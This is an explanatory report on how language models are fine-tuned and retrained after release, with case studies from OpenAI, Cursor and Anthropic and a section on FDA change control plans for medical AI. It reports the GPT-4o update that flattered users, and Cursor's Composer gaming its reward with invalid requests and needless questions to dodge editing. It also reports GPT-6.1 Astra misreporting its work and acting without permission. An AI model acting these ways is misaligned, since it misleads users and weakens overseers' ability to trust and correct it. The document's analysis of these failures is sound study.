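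Adapters did not prevent the loss. With LoRA adapters of various sizes, and with other methods that restrict changes to the weights, accuracy on the untrained facts ended between 78% and 84%, close to the result of ordinary fine-tuning. By contrast, earlier work cited in *InstructReplay* (2026) found that models trained with adapters forget less than fully fine-tuned models, though they also learn less.

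*Self-distillation* prevented most of the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and then added a penalty to the loss whenever the probabilities of the model being trained moved away from the copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty, and lost about 2 points on the old ones instead of 15. These were small models without extended reasoning, so it is unclear how large the problem is in a frontier model.

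Models can also lose their manners, so to speak. Training a chat model on plain documents makes it worse at following instructions. Bhushan and colleagues avoid this by training an adapter on the *base* model, the version from before its developer taught it to chat, and adding the resulting change Δθ to the chat model:

θ(new) = θ(chat) + αΔθ

The factor α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the change to add. Some apparent forgetting may also be recoverable, because studies cited in *InstructReplay* found that the model often still has the ability but responds differently.

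### Knowing a fact and using it

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) examines which conclusions a model can draw from new information. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its context or through fine-tuning.

In one test, the model read sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and then had to choose the director's name from four options. It was almost always right when all the sentences were in its context, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, worse than if it had guessed. The fine-tuned model kept choosing names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question.

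A second test used short encyclopedia-style articles about 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense names. Here fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusion. Putting the articles in the model's context still worked better on reversals and on *syllogisms*, which combine two facts (dogs are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded, so dogs are warm-blooded). It had little advantage when the articles contained only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest. With a smaller Gemini model, fine-tuning worked better on some of these tests.

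Lampinen and colleagues then narrowed the gap by having a model draw inferences from the documents before training. The model rephrased and reversed individual sentences, and it read the whole collection to write out what followed from each document. Fine-tuning on the originals plus these additions often worked as well as putting the documents in the context, and sometimes better. But somebody has to guess which kinds of inference users will need.

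In a follow-up with Gemini 2.5 Flash, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) found that written-out inferences gave no benefit on a second set of invented facts for which nobody had written any. They also used reinforcement learning to train the model to recall relevant facts in its reasoning before answering. That skill carried over to the second set, and on syllogisms the model did almost as well as it did with all the facts in its context.

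The model still struggled with reversals, which require recalling a name from a description. When asked who had swum with a mythical Kraken, it went through the names it could remember, recalled each person's description and checked whether it matched. This can work because the model learned in training to recall descriptions from names. But it has to think of the right name first, and its checks were unreliable, so it did much worse than when the facts were in its context.

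Other results from 2026 also show that models store new facts more easily than they use them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six open models facts from medical and academic databases. The models recalled over 97% of the facts, but they answered only 5% to 18% of questions correctly when they had to use two facts in sequence, such as finding a gene and then the drug that targets it. The gap remained in larger models (up to 8 billion weights).

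The missing information was often in the network. Dai and colleagues copied the model's internal representation of the first item from one layer to another, and accuracy rose to between 2.2 and 6.2 times its previous level. They picked the best layers by checking against the right answers, so the copying helps diagnose the problem but isn't a usable fix. However, a training method based on it nearly doubled accuracy for one family of models. In a related finding, *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that developers can teach a model to answer a new form of question separately from the facts, and that the model can then use that form for other facts too.

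For anyone testing a fine-tuned model, this means that asking it to repeat the training facts proves very little.

### ENGRAM: test the new weights before retiring the notes

If an agent has both notes and training, it may eventually have learned a lesson well enough that it no longer needs the note. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, built a system that checks this before taking notes out of use:

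1. The agent collects records of its own attempts, along with successful demonstrations by a stronger model, and files them by skill.
2. The software selects skills that the agent has partly mastered or that have at least two successful demonstrations.
3. It sets some records aside as test cases and trains an adapter on the others.
4. It runs the test cases on the new model without the stored records, and on the old model with them.
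5. If the new model does well enough on a skill, the software removes most of that skill's records from the searchable store. Otherwise they stay.

If *A*(new) and *A*(old) are the two scores, a skill passes when

A(new) − A(old) ≥ δ and A(new) > α

The margin δ can be negative, which allows a small loss in return for a smaller store. The floor α stops the system from retiring notes just because both versions are bad. In a test on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, one of five skills failed because the old model did better with its notes. On another, the new model beat the old one but didn't reach the 50% floor.

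The three skills that passed accounted for 331 of the 600 records. Yang and colleagues then compared four ways of handling the records, using the same trained model. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| What happened to the records | Still searchable | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all | 600 | 71.1 |
| Removed nearly all after training | 13 | 66.8 |
| Removed 331 at random | 269 | 67.6 |
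| Removed 331 after testing | 269 | 70.9 |

Removing records based on the test lowered the score by 0.2 points, which is small enough to be noise, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 3.5 points. This is good evidence that the test works on one benchmark. It is weaker evidence about agents learning from experience, because 584 of the 600 records came from the benchmark's own training answers.

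ENGRAM archives the removed records so people can restore them. Deleting them, as with ChatGPT's memories, wouldn't undo the training. If a fact changed after its skill had passed, the model might keep giving the old answer until it was trained again, because the system no longer searches for notes on that skill.

### Facts, formats and procedures

Facts that change belong in the model's context. An editor can correct a document in minutes and show users the source, and the model can reverse or combine facts it is given there. Training makes more sense as a supplement for a large, rarely changing collection that people ask about often, particularly if search sometimes misses the relevant document.

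Fine-tuning is much better suited to teaching style and format than new facts. In one experiment, Kaplan and colleagues updated only the model's *attention* weights, which control how it relates tokens to one another. The model learned to answer in the required format but picked up just 1% of the new facts, with little forgetting. The same method also worked on 15,000 ordinary examples of following instructions. A judging model preferred the trained model's answers 47.2% of the time, up from 38.8% before training, and accuracy on known facts didn't fall. Updating all the weights raised the preference rate slightly further, to 50.5%, but lowered accuracy on known facts. A short instruction is still worth trying first, since it takes almost no effort to write and is easy to change.

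It is harder to say whether procedures should be taught through fine-tuning or in the context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends fine-tuning for new reasoning skills, but the best choice seems to depend on how many examples there are. Lampinen and colleagues invented a set of rules for transforming mathematical expressions and taught them by example, using both methods. With only a few examples, putting them in the context worked better. Adding more examples barely changed the in-context results, while the fine-tuning results kept improving.

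In ENGRAM's tests on simulated household chores, where training data was more plentiful, the trained model without notes completed 85.1% of tasks, the untrained model with notes completed 82.1%, and the full system with both completed 90.3%. The agent that Dorovatas and colleagues propose would combine notes and training similarly. A procedure that a team is still revising is better kept in a skill file, because the next change takes only one edit.

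## Fine-tuning after release: a withdrawn GPT-4o update and Cursor's frequent retraining

Fine-tuning on documents gives a model text to imitate. Companies also retrain released models on users' reactions, which show whether someone liked an answer but not what a better one would have been. In April 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, partly on such reactions, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. Cursor retrains its coding models several times a day on users' reactions.

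### From ratings to new weights

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update started with supervised fine-tuning on good responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes responses to a request, software gives each one a score called a *reward*, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

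People can't rate every response that training produces, so developers usually train a second model to predict their ratings. In the standard method, people compare pairs of responses, and this *reward model* learns to give each response a number *r* so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A's number is one higher than B's, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. OpenAI's method may differ.

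Developers want several things from a response, so they add up several rewards with different weights:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

OpenAI rewards a model's answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and for being popular with users.

A retrained model then went through these checks:

1. Offline evaluations score its answers to fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality.
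2. Experienced staff talk to it at length, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
3. Safety tests look mainly for help it might give to malicious users, and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide.
4. An A/B test gives it to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

If OpenAI was satisfied, it released the model to everyone.

### Why the flattery passed

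The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had seemed to help when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Say the main reward gives an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward based on users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has 1 − *w*, then

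R(honest) = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

R(flattering) = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering response scores higher once *w* is above one third. Two changes that each raised *w* by 0.2 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make the model flatter users.

The finished update generally did well in offline evaluations, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that work part of the release process.

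The A/B test also looked good, because the users who tried the update seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, since the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training, and a model that had learned to collect them would do well. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account that OpenAI published first, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A short test can end before people regret advice that they may have liked at first because it agreed with them.

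Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but no tester explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good quantitative results and released the update.

### Four days in April

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new model praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong.

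Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that open every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults across such a large service. Changing the prompt was much quicker but only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later noted that system prompts affect a model's output less than further training.

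Any real improvements in memory or up-to-date knowledge presumably went with the flattery.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a launch even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations. Willison (2025), who had called the first account thin, compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI can change these release rules itself, whereas makers of medical devices can agree planned updates with a regulator in advance.

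### Later tests for flattery

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a sycophancy score as one of its rewards. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), while the fast and reasoning versions of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and 0.040. In early A/B tests of the fast version, sycophantic responses were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

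Those A/B tests measured flattery directly, unlike the April test. But if the grader that supplied the training reward also scored the tests, part of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader scores highly. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same grader for both.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a more general method. Software removes the old model's latest response from each of a set of recent conversations and has the new model write another. A third model grades the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader examines real conversations, so OpenAI can compare its forecast with the new model's actual behaviour.

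In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. When the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests. For one release, GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming nothing would change.

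It isn't clear that this method would have caught the GPT-4o problem. The 20 categories don't include ordinary flattery. The closest are reinforcing delusions and *emotional reliance*, which covers responses that encourage unhealthy dependence on the assistant. The method predicted that emotional reliance would fall from 12.6 cases per 100,000 responses with the previous model to 10.6 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 32.1. The method also replaces only one response in each conversation, so it can't show how a user and a flattering model influence each other over an hour.

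OpenAI also searches real conversations after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. This method is good for finding mistakes that annoy people, such as when the model promises to work in the background but can't, but it may be poor at finding flattery, which can improve people's mood. OpenAI uses mood only to choose conversations for closer reading, not as a reward, which seems wise after what happened with the ratings.

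### Two release decisions in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update to ChatGPT, compares the new models with versions from May and June. In one test, software simulates a difficult user over a long conversation. The share of acceptable responses on self-harm fell from 96.7% with the June version to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI didn't see more bad responses about self-harm in its online trial, so it released the model and said it would keep monitoring and look into why the test and the trial disagreed.

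As in April 2025, OpenAI gave a favourable trial with users more weight than a warning. This online trial was better, because it tested directly for the bad responses, and the offline conversations were deliberately hard. But OpenAI gives no figures for the trial, and a small one could easily miss a change in something so rare. Williams and colleagues found that 3.7 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4 were unsafe responses on self-harm. At that rate, a trial with 100,000 responses in each group would produce about four cases per group, far too few to detect a rise of 50%.

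In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because of the model's behaviour. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the model had become worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

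In 2025 OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress rather than to block launches. The cancellation is the clearest sign that OpenAI enforces the new rule, at least for deception and unauthorised actions. It is less clear that OpenAI would cancel a model that users loved and whose only fault was flattering them.

### Cursor Tab: when to suggest nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a huge record of accepted and rejected suggestions. Too many wrong suggestions are distracting, and the next edit is sometimes impossible to predict, so the model should sometimes suggest nothing.

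One solution is to filter out bad suggestions. The programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot scored suggestions with a small statistical model and hid any that scored below 15%. The model had 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain instead trained Cursor's Tab model itself to make fewer bad suggestions, as they describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

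In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A hundred suggestions that each have a 10% chance of being accepted would earn 10 × 0.75 − 90 × 0.25 = −15 on average, so it is better for the model to make no suggestion. At a 40% chance, they would earn +15. Developers can set any threshold *t* the same way, with a reward of 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

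Training uses the *policy gradient*, a formula for the change in the weights that raises the average reward *J* fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model did (a particular suggestion, or none), *R* is the reward and π is the probability the model gave that action. Training adjusts the weights to make accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. Other things being equal, an acceptance has three times as strong an effect as a rejection. The model never has to estimate *p* explicitly.

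Cursor has to compute the average, written E, over actions by the model it is training. After an update, the old data comes from a model that behaved differently. If the new version has stopped making one kind of bad suggestion, training on thousands of old rejections would keep pushing it away from that kind, perhaps much too far. Cursor therefore releases a new version, or *checkpoint*, before it gathers data for the next step. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

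The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, and the benefit was that users saw fewer suggestions they would reject. For example, if users accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, they would accept 30 out of every 100 and reject 70. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 30 and reject 49.

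That is an improvement for anyone who finds bad suggestions distracting. It doesn't show that the accepted code was better, since programmers sometimes accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

### Composer and its ways of scoring zero

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company produces a new checkpoint as often as every five hours:

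1. Software collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. Training adjusts all the weights.
3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on its own tests, including one called CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to users.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses took 10.3% less time. Cursor doesn't report the number of users or the uncertainty. These measures are close to what the training rewards, as thumbs-up ratings were in OpenAI's test. But code that stays in a project is a stronger sign of quality than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has usually run it.

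The training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores, a problem known as *reward hacking*. To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a request in a fixed format, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid request. Composer learned to write invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

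Composer also began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward function didn't penalize asking too many. Staff noticed in their monitoring that the share of responses containing edits was declining, and they changed the reward. Without that change, the share would have fallen sharply.

Tab scores zero when it shows nothing, which is the right choice when a good suggestion is unlikely. Composer's two habits also let it score roughly zero, but a user who has asked for an edit usually wants more than silence or another question.

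Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because people with work to finish will notice it. If the reward measures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model. The GPT-4o update shows that this condition matters even with real users, many of whom liked the flattery. Programmers are probably harder to please with bad work, since code that doesn't run soon fails. But a security hole or a design that will be hard to change may not annoy anyone for months, and Composer currently gets its feedback within about an hour.

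For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2, and it reports that doing so can also cause unexpected reward hacking. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests.

### Claude Code: worse results with the same weights

In March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the model, rather than in the model itself. The changes did not affect developers who used Claude directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

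| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Tests showed slightly worse results, and Anthropic accepted them in return for speed |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | The initial tests showed no regression |

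Anthropic lowered the default effort setting because, at high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic told users about the change and made it easier to choose another setting, but most kept the default. Enough users complained that Anthropic reversed the change.

The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but no longer had the record of why it had made its earlier decisions, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. Staff had trouble reproducing it, partly because an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions.

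The system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested this for weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose the success rate falls from 70% to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about

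(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,800

attempts with each version of the prompt. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number, but a few hundred attempts would often show nothing.

InfoQ (2026) reports that an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, also found signs of the decline when she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from researching the code first to editing it straight away. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm everything in her analysis. Claude Code users can check for such changes because they have detailed records of what the agent did, whereas a ChatGPT user in April 2025 had only an impression that the model had become too nice.

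### Finding a fault before and after release

| Case | Signs before release | How the fault came to light | Time until the fix began |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Some expert testers felt uneasy | Users' feedback and OpenAI's monitoring | About 3 days |
| Composer's needless questions | None reported | Cursor's monitoring of how often it edited code | Not reported |
| Claude Code, lower effort | A slight drop in test results | Users' complaints | 34 days |
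| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | None | Users' reports, then over a week of investigation | 15 days |
| Claude Code, length limits | None in the initial tests | Wider tests during the investigation | 4 days |

OpenAI had the clearest warning and responded fastest. Its fault appeared in ordinary conversations with everyone who used the new model, so a weekend of feedback was enough to reveal it. Anthropic's faults affected different groups of users at different times, and for weeks the reports looked like normal variation. A bug that lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points but affects only one session in 20 lowers the overall rate by one point. Splitting the results by type of session would make such a bug much easier to see, if someone thought to separate the sessions that had been idle.

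Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change, and to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get. Changes that might make Claude less capable will run for a trial period, called a *soak period*, before wider release, and then reach users gradually.

A gradual release limits how many people a bad update can reach, but developers will find the fault only if they measure something it affects. OpenAI had tried its GPT-4o update on a small group, and the results encouraged it to go ahead. A longer trial with the same ratings might only have made the company more confident. A soak period would probably have helped with the Claude Code bug, because the fault took time to appear and users disliked its effects.

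Cursor's five-hour cycle lets staff correct a problem quickly once they know what is wrong, but it leaves very little time for the long, informal testing that gave OpenAI its only warning. As with edited prompts, small losses could also add up unless Cursor compares new checkpoints with much older ones.

### What putting back the old weights leaves behind

At Cursor's fastest pace, a fault that staff notice after a week is already in more than 30 checkpoints. They could restore the version from before the fault, but they would lose a week of other improvements. Correcting the reward and training further keeps those improvements, and Cursor did this to fix the needless questions.

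A fault can also survive in data that the model wrote. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked for the word to be included when OpenAI looked into the complaints.

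The cause was a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score a response higher if it mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, a rate nearly 80 times that of other responses. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions rose by almost the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt.

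Some of the model's responses then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered words for creatures out of its training data. By then it had already begun to train GPT-5.5, whose fine-tuning examples contained many mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex against mentioning them.

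## Medical devices whose updates are approved in advance

A company that sells diagnostic software in the United States generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, whereas Cursor can release a retrained model as soon as its own tests look good. More than 1,500 devices that use machine learning had FDA authorisation by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a proposed system for supervising such devices. Devices on the market generally have locked models, which stay as they were when the FDA authorised them.

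In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker of a medical device describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can release those updates without applying again.

### The law and the guidance

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers every type of device, as the FDA pointed out in a January 2025 webinar. Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA can also set performance requirements for updates and require the maker to notify people if an updated device doesn't work as intended.

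Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the *predicate*. If a device has been changed under a plan, the U.S. Code allows only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes to serve as a predicate. Otherwise, companies could justify new devices by comparing them with versions the FDA had never reviewed. A changed version can become a predicate if the FDA later clears it in a new application.

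FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain three parts. The current edition, published in August 2025, recommends the same three. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current edition also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new application.

The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan is legally binding. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally considered "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or a court injunction.

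### What goes into a plan

The first part, the *description of modifications*, lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from another model of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. The maker also says how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

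The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will carry out each change:

1. For data, it explains where new cases will come from and how the maker will keep test cases separate from training cases.
2. For retraining, it says which parts of the software can change and what will trigger the work, such as a certain number of new cases or a drift in the data.
3. For testing, it sets the pass marks in advance. The maker compares the new version with both the most recent version and the original device, which helps to catch small losses that build up over many updates.
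4. For release, it describes how the maker will install the update, tell users what has changed and monitor the results.

If an update misses its pass mark, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the update. The maker can test again only if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes might affect one another, and their combined effect. The combined effect matters because changes can look helpful when tested separately, as each change did in the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

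The FDA reviews the plan once, and the maker's staff then approve each update. The FDA does not intend to reassess updates that followed the plan, even when the maker later applies for something else. The maker has to keep the test records, but an update may affect patients before anyone outside the company checks them.

### Fibresolve: three permitted changes

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists consider the result alongside other evidence. The FDA first authorised it in 2024. Imvaria applied to add a change plan on June 30, 2025, and the FDA cleared it 130 days later, on November 7.

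The public summary published with the FDA's clearance letter (FDA, 2025) lists three changes Imvaria can make: altering the model's architecture, training it on new data, and adding information other than images, such as age, sex and the results of breathing tests. For all three, the summary identifies the main risk as worse accuracy or worse performance on new kinds of patients. Imvaria must test the software and show that the updated model is at least "non-inferior", using the same statistical standards as in the original authorisation.

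The summary gives no figure for "non-inferior", so a doctor reading it couldn't tell whether an update might lose one percentage point of accuracy or ten. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Imvaria's chief executive, gives the limits. An update must have a sensitivity (the share of patients with IPF that the device flags) above 30% and a specificity (the share of patients without IPF that it doesn't flag) above 80%. Neither may be more than 10 percentage points lower than the earlier version's.

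The paper reports on version 2, which adds a second model that considers age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. If any of that information is missing, the software falls back on version 1. Both versions analysed the same 300 patients, including 137 with the thin-slice scans that the device is meant for:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
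| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

An update passes the 10-point test if the whole confidence interval for the difference between versions lies above −10. The interval for sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1, so version 2 passed easily. This is good evidence that the update did no serious harm on these patients, but weaker evidence of improvement. The percentages imply that the versions disagreed about ten patients and that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time.

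The fixed minimum of 30% sensitivity is strict in practice because the test set has only 83 patients with IPF. At the usual 5% significance level, a version would have to flag at least 33 of them to show that its sensitivity is above 30%. Version 1 flagged 34, so an update could miss only one more patient and still pass. The 10-point margin alone would probably let it miss three or four more.

These limits can't make up for weaknesses in the test. In *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, its summary of the original authorisation, the FDA disagreed with how Imvaria had set its targets. Imvaria had compared the device's sensitivity with that of experts who flagged few patients, but had compared its specificity with a fixed 80%, which was lower than the experts'. Both choices favoured the device. The FDA concluded that Fibresolve offered "a small probable benefit".

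The scans also dated from 2005 to 2018, so the FDA required a further study with modern scans once the device was on sale. Version 2's test used the old scans again. Using the same patients makes it easier to compare two versions, but it can't show how either performs on today's scanners. The more updates Imvaria tests on these 300 patients, the greater the risk of choosing a version that does well on them only by chance.

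Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the change plan as part of the 2024 authorisation, but the FDA database lists it under the November 2025 clearance.

### How many devices have plans

Few makers of AI-enabled medical devices use predetermined change control plans, under which the FDA approves updates in advance. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

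Other counts don't match the 43 devices with plans that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, found plans for another 22 radiology devices from 2025, bringing the total to 50. The studies may have used different definitions, but the public records are also unreliable. In the radiology study, the FDA's database and its summaries were inconsistent for 9 of the 34 devices with plans.

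The summaries vary in detail too. Of the plans that Dabek and colleagues studied, 90% had a public list of changes, 83% a protocol and 72% an impact assessment. In the radiology study, summaries averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness, and some scored 0. None described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or a level of drift that would trigger retraining.

The plans themselves may contain this information, since makers can keep trade secrets out of the public documents, but hospitals can't check. The FDA's database of adverse events won't provide it either because, as *AEGIS* points out, a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event. If a device slowly became worse at reading scans from a new machine, the maker's own monitoring might be the only way to find out.

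Dabek and colleagues don't know why so few makers use the plans. One likely reason is that makers have to know before they apply what they will want to change. Some may also have no updates in mind that would justify the extra work.

### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception but explains it in much less detail. A high-risk AI system needs a new *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any *substantial modification*. Broadly, this is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

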